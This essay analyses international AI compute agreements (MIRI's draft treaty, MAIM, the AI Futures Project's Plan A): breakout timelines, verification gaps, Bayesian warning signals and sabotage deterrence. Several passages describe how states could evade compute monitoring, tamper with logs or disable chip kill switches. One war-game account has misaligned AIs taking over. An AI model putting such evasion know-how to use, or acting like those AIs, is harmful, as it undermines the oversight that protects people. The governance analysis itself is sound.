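The draft AI agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 includes inspectors and terms for ending the agreement, which the 1958 nuclear test moratorium lacked. It describes both in enough detail to work out what a rival would see if a signatory began to rebuild its AI program. No government has signed this draft or anything like it, so the signatory here is hypothetical.

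### The limits and the way out

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only if the developer submits its code and data for review and American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing. It caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The agreement could stop people from making large improvements to these models, but not from running them.

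Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips into declared facilities. Monitoring there would be continuous, and could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. Operators could be required to declare what their chips were doing, and the agreement's technical body could rerun some of the declared work to check. If it could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft also requires fourteen days' notice before anyone moves chips to another site. That rule would not cover switching chips from serving users to training, which is the step that matters most, because the chips can stay in the same building.

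Under the draft, a country may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or disable them under supervision. Withdrawal therefore gives a country no lawful way to resume large-scale training. A government that wanted to train again would have little reason to give notice first, and would probably take its early steps while still claiming to comply.

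In a post about countries outside its proposed agreement, MIRI describes members that want to leave as an outsized risk, because members would own most of the world's AI hardware. MIRI's draft agreement has no rules for rearming like those Michael O'Hanlon wanted in a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic whoever builds it, so it sees no safe way to answer one country's training run with another.

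### Seven hours and twenty-nine days

Suppose the signatory has 100,000 chips in one data center, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

Dividing the size of a run by this number gives the time the run takes. For comparison, MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

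| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | The draft's limit on further training of older models | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | The draft's limit on new models | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 and about 30 other models exceeded this by 2025 | 3 days |
| 10^26 | A hundred times the draft's limit on new models | 29 days |

These estimates don't include the time needed to prepare the data and software. But an H100 runs about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic, which could halve the estimates.

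Russia expected in 1913 to mobilize in thirteen to fifteen days, and France planned to have its last divisions and supplies in place on the seventeenth day. The largest training run in the table takes about twice as long. But the signatory would break the agreement on the first day, sooner than a French reservist could have reached the frontier in 1914.

The draft's procedures for handling complaints are slower than this. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In 36 hours the 100,000 chips could perform five times the permitted number of operations, and in five days seventeen times the permitted number. The complaining government can also ask for a challenge inspection, which the accused must allow within 24 hours of approval. But a council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and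 China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues based the five days on a ten-day deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they say even five days may be too long.

Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that keeping the chips makes breakout too quick. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and a will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

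The amount of computation is also a worse measure of the danger than the number of mobilized corps was in 1914. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If a country secretly kept up that pace of research for two years, a seven-hour run would produce what had taken nine times as much computation when the agreement began, and a rival that counted only chips and hours would miss the improvement.

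The two main signatories would also restart on unequal terms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If each country moved the same share of its compute back to training, a run that took the United States 29 days would take China about 260, so China would have to start more than seven months earlier to finish at the same time. The United States could therefore wait to see what an ambiguous Chinese step meant, like Britain in Jervis's comparison, while China, like Austria, would have good reason to react to small disturbances.

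### Five steps back toward training

No country has taken these steps under an agreement, so the speeds are rough estimates.

| Step | Speed | Visibility | Innocent explanations | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting chips from serving users to training | Minutes to hours | Good for inspectors on site, poor from outside | Permitted training, safety tests, a fall in demand | Minutes, but any trained model remains |
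| Reconnecting clusters | Hours if software limits the connections, weeks if cables do | Good on site | Repairs, upgrades | About as long as the step itself |
| Recalling researchers | Days to weeks | Poor | Permitted research, ordinary hiring | Days, but they keep what they have learned |
| Tightening security | Days to months | Partial | A theft, a cyberattack, a spy | Easy, but governments rarely want to |
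| Restricting inspectors | Hours | Immediate | Alleged spying, an accident, a diplomatic quarrel | Hours, but with a gap in the record |

A government that wanted to hide its intentions would probably change this order, starting with the researchers, who are hardest for outsiders to watch, and leaving the inspectors alone for as long as possible.

How noticeable the first step is depends on how many chips have to move. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In its hypothetical example, 64 percent of compute goes to making models more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 7 percent sits idle. After a deliberate slowdown, the share for improving models falls to about 20 percent and the share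 for customers rises to 51 percent.

Going back to the first division would take away more than 60 percent of the compute that customers had been using. They would notice slower service or higher prices, even if no inspector was watching. They might not notice a smaller shift. If a country had 1.5 million chips and 7 percent of them were idle, it could find the 100,000 it needed without turning any customers away, provided it could connect them.

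Auditors could narrow this gap but not close it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the main way around almost any limit on AI development is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. In supplements to the compute proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that companies' own logs would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of the compute, then 6,000 of our 100,000 chips could be used for something else. They would take about five days to reach 10^24 FLOP and sixteen months to reach 10^26. Audits this accurate could therefore rule out a quick run a hundred times larger than MIRI's limit, but not a breach of the limit itself.

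Reconnecting clusters is the step most like moving an army by rail. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data in training than in inference. Inspectors could therefore require low-capacity cables that are fast enough to serve users but too slow for training. Crews would have to recable a very large building in front of the cameras to undo this. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building limits into the hardware, such as caps on the number of operations and fixed sets of chips, though they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop.

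Limits on cable capacity may also become less useful if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting many tasks and receiving grades for its attempts. Much of this work consists of running the model, which looks like ordinary inference, so low-capacity cables would hinder developers less.

AI researchers are few enough that a government could call them back quietly, which it could not do with reservists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ around 5,000 technical staff, and they quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. The draft agreement would let inspectors interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. It also offers asylum to people who report violations, which might deter a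 government more than the interviews, since any of the 150 could report the others.

Tightening security makes sense before a large training run, because the resulting model would be worth stealing, but it makes just as much sense after a break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a breach involving the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that resumes work after such a pause can move its chips back to training behind stronger defenses without having deceived any rival.

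Restricting inspectors is the most alarming step, but a government could do even this lawfully. The draft lets sensitive facilities rely more on automated monitoring and less on visits by foreign inspectors, so a government could ask to reclassify a data center as sensitive on security grounds. A government that expelled inspectors outright could easily readmit them the next morning, but in 24 hours without monitoring, 100,000 chips could complete a training run more than three times the limit. The returning inspectors would have to work out from whatever records survived whether such a run had taken place.

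### How much one step should worry a rival

Suppose the rival government initially puts the chance of breakout at 5 percent. It then sees a step that would occur in 90 percent of breakouts but also in 10 percent of innocent cases. These numbers are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

In 1,000 such situations, 50 would be breakouts, and the rival would see the step in 45 of them. The other 950 would be innocent, and it would see the step in 95 of those. It would therefore see the step 140 times in all, and 45 of those times, or 32 percent, there would really be a breakout. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

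0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

In the game used earlier to illustrate Schelling's argument, a government starts rebuilding when it puts this chance above 43 percent, or above 20 percent if a head start is more valuable. A belief of 32 percent lies between these thresholds, so the same evidence would lead a government with less to gain from a head start to wait and one with more to gain to join the race, although both would think the step was about twice as likely to be innocent as not.

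MIRI expects something similar once a country makes a dash for superintelligence. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had their own chips and weren't sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race as well. The calculation suggests that they might do this even if no country had made a dash.

A second step would be weaker evidence of a breakout than it seemed, because innocent causes often produce several steps at once. A government that found a foreign spy in a data center might tighten security, bring in trusted staff and shut out the inspectors on the same day. Suppose that after the first step, the second follows in 90 percent of breakouts and 60 percent of innocent cases. The rival's belief in a breakout then rises only from 32 to about 42 percent, just below the higher threshold. An intelligence service that treated the second step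 as independent of the first and equally strong evidence would overstate the danger, putting it at 81 percent.

Some steps are weak evidence of a breakout even on their own. If governments tightened security in 90 percent of breakouts and 60 percent of innocent cases, seeing tighter security would raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a breakout from 5 percent to only about 7 percent.

Much therefore depends on how often each step occurs for innocent reasons. After a few quiet years under an agreement, inspectors would begin to learn this from seeing how often data centers replace cables, change workloads or ask for tighter security. A crisis in the first months would be more dangerous because both governments would still be guessing how common these steps are.

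### Anthropic's delayed training run

The AI company Anthropic recently postponed a large training run that it still plans to carry out. The run is the pretraining, or first stage of training, of its next model, and chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

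This was one company's voluntary choice, made without an agreement or foreign inspectors, but it shows how much outsiders depend on what a developer tells them. Amodei published the essay on 30 November, so the public heard of the delay only after it had begun. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other work. People outside the company can read these statements but have no public way to check how the chips set aside for the run are being used, or whether the run would have been ready to start in November.

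The length of the delay also doesn't determine how much it slows progress, because pretraining is only one part of developing a model and work on the other parts can continue in the meantime. A rival government that assumed six weeks without pretraining meant six weeks without progress could be badly mistaken.

If Anthropic keeps to its plan, its chips will begin a very large training run in January, behind tighter security, and some of the reassigned staff may return to their old teams. These changes would match up to three of the five preparatory steps, but an observer who had read the announcement would expect them. A restart on the announced date is about as likely from an innocent developer as from one planning a breakout, so by Bayes' rule it should leave a suspicion of 5 percent roughly unchanged. A restart in mid-December would be much more informative.

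A developer could also use an announced restart as cover for training something far larger than it had said. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, raised the general problem in September 2026, after Anthropic had made some earlier, temporary changes of pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's delay is fairly predictable, apart from the words "at least", but outsiders cannot verify it.

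This limits its value as a signal to China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the delay is a large sacrifice, and Slantchev's argument about mobilization suggests that such a sacrifice should be more convincing than a promise. But Chinese officials would have to believe that Anthropic was really making it, and that its American competitors were not using the six weeks to overtake it.

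### Where the comparison with 1914 is weak

An operator can stop a training run in minutes, save its state and resume later. A government that said it couldn't stop for technical reasons, as Nicholas II, Wilhelm II and Colonel Straub did in 1914, would have trouble persuading a rival whose engineers used similar systems. Leaders who wanted to step back from an AI crisis would therefore find it much easier than the leaders of 1914 did.

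The results of a run are harder to undo. An army loses a soldier when a reservist goes home, but an operator that stops a 29-day run after ten days still has a partly trained model that has used about 35 times the permitted computation. The model is a set of files, and its owner cannot prove that every copy has been deleted. Stopping quickly would prevent further gains, but the rival would still face those already made.

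A training run also doesn't depend on anything like a national railway timetable. Russia's generals feared that a partial mobilization would ruin a general one, but a country that trained on a tenth of its chips could add the rest later without much confusion. It could also pause for talks and lose only the days it spent talking. Germany's plan required an attack on Liège by the third day of mobilization, and nothing in the technology of AI training imposes such a deadline. This difference is the strongest objection to the analogy, because the hurry of July 1914 came largely from such plans.

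Governments could still put themselves under time pressure. German planners chose to rush to Liège, and a plan to disable a rival's data centers at the first sign of training would create similar pressure. The lack of a timetable also makes the danger harder to judge, because a government watching a training run would not know how long it could safely wait and might assume it had to act on the first day.

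Finally, moving compute back to training can alarm a rival only if the rival notices. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues from outside, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require access to the site or to the chips.

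Secrecy would prevent some false alarms, but it would also make calm periods less reassuring. In the earlier example, a rival with excellent monitoring that does not see the step can lower its estimate of the chance of breakout from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. A rival whose monitors miss the step half the time can lower it only to 3 percent, so it will remain more suspicious even in years when nobody is cheating.

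The designers of an agreement can partly choose how closely a restart would resemble mobilization. If they allow fast connections between chips, a signatory could switch to training within hours, perhaps unnoticed. If they require slow cables, switching would take weeks of conspicuous work. A rival would be more alarmed when that work began, since there would be few innocent reasons for it, but the rival would have those weeks to ask for an explanation.

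## Threats to destroy a rival's compute

A government that asked for an explanation and got a poor one would need another way to respond. It could start training too, but that would begin the race the agreement was meant to prevent. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in Time magazine that countries that had agreed to stop developing the most advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

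Two later proposals would use such threats to keep the peace. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would rely on each side's fear of sabotage and could work without a treaty. Plan A is a treaty under which the United States and China would each put their new data centers where the other could destroy them. No government has adopted either proposal.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, predicted that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. The rival would threaten the same in return. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates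 the case and answers its critics.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligent AI could invent weapons so quickly that even nuclear deterrence might fail, and that other states could not rely on its promises. The most likely route to such a lead is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans and design their successors. A recursion might also end with nobody in control, so even the developer's allies would worry. For now, other states could probably interrupt a recursion, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

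The threats would escalate in steps. A government might start with spying, then interfere covertly with the project, then launch open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it might bomb the data centers or their power supply. Delaney's summary of the proposal in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes this possibility. To keep the escalation from leading to war, the proposal's supporters want governments to explain the steps to one another beforehand and discuss which activities would trigger them. They also want data centers to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and open enough that rivals can see what happens inside.

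Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on acting before a rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Much of this sabotage is closer to preventive action, because the saboteur fears how the project's success would change the balance of power.

MAIM could still make governments more patient, because a government that is confident it could stop a rival's project next month has less reason to attack it this month. In the Cold War, Schelling wanted weapons that could survive an attack so that their owner could safely wait, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable so that the owner's rival can.

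This makes it dangerous to protect a project. Tighter security is normally weak evidence of a breakout, but under MAIM, strong enough protection would alarm a rival whatever its purpose, because the rival would soon be unable to intervene. As in Tarar's model of mobilization, the rival might attack before the protection was in place. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments to avoid drastic hardening, and would regard a state as belligerent if it hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate. But an AI company needs good security to keep its models away from criminals and terrorists, and nobody has established how much security is too much.

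Another objection is that sabotage may not do enough harm to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND point out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would lose by giving the project up voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that tried anyway, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. This is a reasonable answer, but it describes a threat that slows and steers a determined rival without stopping it, which is less than the name "mutual assured malfunction" suggests.

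### When does a project become intolerable?

By noon on 31 July 1914, Berlin knew that Russia had called up its reservists. AI research may involve no equally definite step for rivals to detect. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and prompt strikes on AI facilities, but that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines. In a summary of papers from Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate.

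Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion. They think an attack would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation with no human involvement. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months to years, and that if it were faster, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines.

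They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify their positions through regular talks, and if talks failed, the first acts of sabotage would show that someone had crossed a line.

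The power grid is a poor comparison. A government can easily stay well away from destroying another country's grid, and everyone would notice if it didn't. But AI companies approach a recursion through their ordinary work, as they hand more of their research to AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most of the leading ones plan to reach it. When every competitor is moving toward an ambiguous limit, each has to guess when its rival will strike. Vague laws also work partly because a court eventually decides what they mean, and there is no court to do this for two superpowers.

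Another reason sabotage would be an unreliable warning is that it can be anonymous. The victim would not learn from it which government objects, or to what, and might even mistake it for a technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, and they may be right.

The danger also depends on whether superintelligence would be as decisive as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Wildeford and Delaney doubt it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a government that fell behind would still have its nuclear deterrent and so could wait,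 much as the United States could when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

In a crisis, however, leaders act on what they believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would work only if the main powers shared some basic beliefs about AI, and that a state that could not sabotage a rival by other means might see few alternatives to nuclear threats. Better chips and algorithms would also make deterrence temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some of this. They hope MAIM will last some years, until states can agree on something more stable, and they say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war to falling behind for good. They argue that the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM.

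Researchers at RAND have proposed making states less vulnerable instead of threatening to destroy a rival's compute. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States use resilience to reduce the risk of conflict, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. If a country could withstand the first effects of a rival's breakout, it would have more time to respond and less need to attack on suspicion.

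### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed the opposite in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would deliberately make both countries' new AI infrastructure vulnerable. The plan is written as a story about the years to 2040, but the AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo from late July.

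In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, when they are perhaps a year from an intelligence explosion, the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the story's text, puts the share of old chips they could trace at 98.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The chips go to data centers that both sides can audit. Companies must publish what their research data centers do, including their training methods, so that rivals and the public can follow the work as it happens. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then help work out how to build superintelligence safely.

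Each government would hold back risky new algorithms but let the number of chips keep growing. Kokotajlo thinks this is the safer way to make progress because larger versions of familiar systems are less likely than new designs to behave unexpectedly. Spare compute would also let developers use safer methods that need more of it. For example, an AI that reasons in written words is easier to monitor than one that reasons in a form people can't read, but it may need, say, ten times as much compute.

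If the deal collapsed after a few years, however, everyone would resume the race with far more chips than before. The proposal therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each power could destroy the data centers that the other had built since the deal began. It recommends using two methods together. American chips would need a regular coded message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada.

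Kokotajlo expects that if troops arrived to seize a data center, its operators would wreck the chips first so that the enemy couldn't use them. The loss would be enormous, but few people would die. If China had to fire missiles at data centers outside Washington instead, the attack could easily start a world war. He wants destroying compute to be an alternative to such a war, though he admits it could still lead to one.

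Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests, and that vulnerability does not necessarily bring stability. Kokotajlo responds to the first objection that other countries could take their place. He thinks several would volunteer, because hosting a superpower's data centers would give them money and influence. That is plausible, but the influence would include the ability to seize or destroy the chips, and the two governments would have to trust every host not to use it.

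### From a year to less than a day

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings for studying the fire. If the fire got in, it would spread much faster than before.

His figures come from the AI Futures Project's estimates. In the scenario, the world's stock of compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it by 10^2.1, or a little over 100. Another year at that rate and six years of slower growth multiply it by roughly 100 again, so by 2040 it has grown about 10,000-fold. The AI Futures Project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 5^2 = 25 times faster, and a 10,000-fold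 increase about 5^4 = 625 times faster.

The table applies these factors to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The last column assumes that the rival needs three days to notice and respond.

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion | Share complete after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | Under 1 percent |
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 20 percent |
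| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | All of it |

The 2040 figure is sensitive to the assumptions. For the slower years, the AI Futures Project gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude, and Davidson uses 0.2. The explosion would take about a day and a half at the low end and about five hours at the high end.

The factor of 5 also probably would not hold through four tenfold increases in a row, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. If 5 percent of the original year, about 18 days, could not be shortened, the explosion would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. A government would have weeks to respond instead of hours, though still far less than a year. Davidson's argument therefore holds even if there is a large error in the 2040 figure. It also weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's assurance that rivals would have months to years, at least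 in a world that kept adding chips.

Algorithms are part of the problem, as well as compute. Under Plan A, companies can study new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately.

### Why each side would want to go first

Suppose neither government wants an intelligence explosion, but each thinks the other might start one in secret. In 2030, a government that found out after three days would be barely behind, but in 2040 it might not find out until its rival had superintelligence. If it thought this at all likely, it would be tempted to start its own explosion to avoid being crushed, and its rival would know that.

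In the invented game used earlier to illustrate Schelling's argument, a government that could partly catch up would tolerate up to a 75 percent chance that its rival was starting. The limit fell to 20 percent if it could not catch up and a head start was especially valuable. Under Plan A, the growing stock of chips would push both governments toward the lower limit, even if neither became more aggressive.

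Davidson expects more and more companies and countries to gain the compute and software they need during the 2030s, so the number of possible cheats would rise at the same time. If two projects each had a 3 percent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 6 percent. With ten such projects it would be about 26 percent, enough to make a government that accepts at most a 20 percent risk start its own project.

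Plan A would also shrink the United States' lead over China. By Davidson's figures, the United States would start with about ten times China's compute but have less than twice as much by 2040, and publication would let China catch up on algorithms. Kokotajlo stresses that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. But an American president who expected the lead to keep shrinking would have a reason for preventive action, whatever China intended.

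The threat of destruction is meant to counter these temptations by making a head start worthless. It works only if each side expects the other to notice a violation, be able to respond in time, and carry out the threat, and Davidson doubts all three conditions.

### Noticing a violation and stopping it

If the violator was partway through an intelligence explosion, a delay of a few days might let it copy its models and discoveries to a safe place before it lost its data centers, and so start the next race well ahead. Davidson also expects a determined state to tamper with the monitoring, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AIs. He suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to help look for weaknesses in the monitoring, but concedes that the people trying to strengthen it would have to look for them too.

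In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo answers that nearly everyone would be watching. If a company had to publish its logs continuously, experts at rival companies would see them at once and would want to expose any misbehavior. If auditors instead visited once a month, the company could misbehave between visits, and it might pass off dangerous work as safety research to officials who didn't know better.

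This addresses the problem of slow or inexpert auditors well. It helps less if a state tampers with the monitoring and publishes false logs. Even if the logs are accurate, their readers would still have to persuade a president to act, and by 2040 they might have to do so overnight.

Even after a prompt decision, the response might fail, because the violator could already have disabled the switches on its chips and flown in troops to defend the data centers. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centers and from the host country. If a third power such as Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and could not stop China and Europe if they worked together.

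### Would a government go through with it?

Davidson worries most that fear of retaliation would protect a country that broke the deal under Plan A. In the Cold War, a government refrained from a nuclear attack because it knew the other side would retaliate. If the same logic applied to Plan A and the United States broke the deal, China would refrain from destroying American data centers because the United States would then destroy China's.

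Carrying out the threat would become more destructive every year. To stop a violator from quickly rebuilding, its rival would also have to destroy its chip factories and the robots that could build more of them, so Plan A puts these in exposed zones. Over time, the factories and robots would come to make up most of the physical economy, and the violator would destroy just as much in return. Davidson points out that the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied successfully to remove American export controls on its chips, and expects vastly more pressure against this arrangement. A new president also might not share the fear that had justified the deal.

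Kokotajlo agrees the costs would be huge and says they should be. If they were small, governments might threaten destruction over a tariff. He wants them high enough that a government would use destruction only to stop something worse, such as a rival's bid for total dominance, and would handle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company discovers how to make AIs learn on the job, a technique that would undermine existing safety checks. Chinese regulators approve it and American regulators object. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until both countries ban it.

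Kokotajlo also accepts that the threat might fail. A future president might believe that American companies could by then build superintelligence safely, and let them proceed. Other governments might be "too chicken" to destroy the data centers, because things would probably turn out fine. He argues that this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had years to study the danger, and if other governments declined to act, they must have thought the risk was fairly low.

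They might also decline because they would now lose too much by acting. Suppose a government values the loss from a disastrous intelligence explosion at 100 and the loss from mutual destruction of compute at 10. It should act if it puts the chance of disaster above 10 percent. After some years of growth, the loss from mutual destruction might be 40, and the same government would tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent. Its failure to act would then be weak evidence of safety. Politics turned this way in one of the AI Futures Project's war games, which used a cruder version of the plan. A new administration abandoned the restrictions after a few years, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening about twice in roughly ten games, though the players began by assuming that both governments wanted a deal.

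Treaties normally set up procedures for settling disputes, but Plan A has none for disputes between governments. It is therefore unclear what would happen between an argument and the destruction of both economies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* likens the result to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied in the essay's comments that he would welcome a better structure, but that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came.

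The switches on the chips might provide a milder step. If chips that stopped for lack of a code could restart when it arrived, a government could withhold the code for a day while it asked for an explanation. The other side would probably do the same, and each would lose a day's output instead of all its compute. This would resemble the mutual reductions that ended the standoff of 1912–13. It would not work against a violator that had already disabled its switches.

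The essayist adds in the comments that radar stations can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only as a disagreement among experts. If nobody can be sure when the threat applies, a government considering the deal will worry more that its rival might destroy its compute for some other reason. China might do so if its economy depended less on chips, or an unstable American president might on impulse.

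Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators might make bad judgments, and that people who are very afraid of this should prefer to shut down AI development altogether.

The United States would also have a stronger incentive than China to carry out the threat. Each country would keep some compute in storage that its rival could not reach, about as much as it had before the deal. By Davidson's figures, mutual destruction would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. If Chinese leaders noticed that the United States would gain this advantage by punishing China, they would have reason to doubt that American threats were only about safety.

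### Taking the decision out of human hands

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments could get around weak will by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A violator could then no longer hope that a nervous president would hesitate, and the response would come within minutes.

Such a system would be a limit that governments chose for themselves, like the German army's lack of a current plan for deploying in the east. Automation compares well with the German plan in two respects. The General Staff kept the Liège attack secret, so the plan shortened the time for diplomacy without making anyone more cautious. Governments would announce an automated response, because it could deter only those who knew about it. It would also be meant to prevent a race, whereas the attack on Liège was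 the first step in a war.

But it would remove the chance to reconsider that Nicholas II used on the evening of 29 July 1914, when he telephoned to stop the order for general mobilization. A false alarm would destroy both economies before anyone could correct it. If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of mistaking permitted work for a violation, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be about 31 percent. A daily chance of 1 in 100,000 would bring that below 4 percent. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate with a few months of testing, and an adversary might deliberately try to trigger the system.

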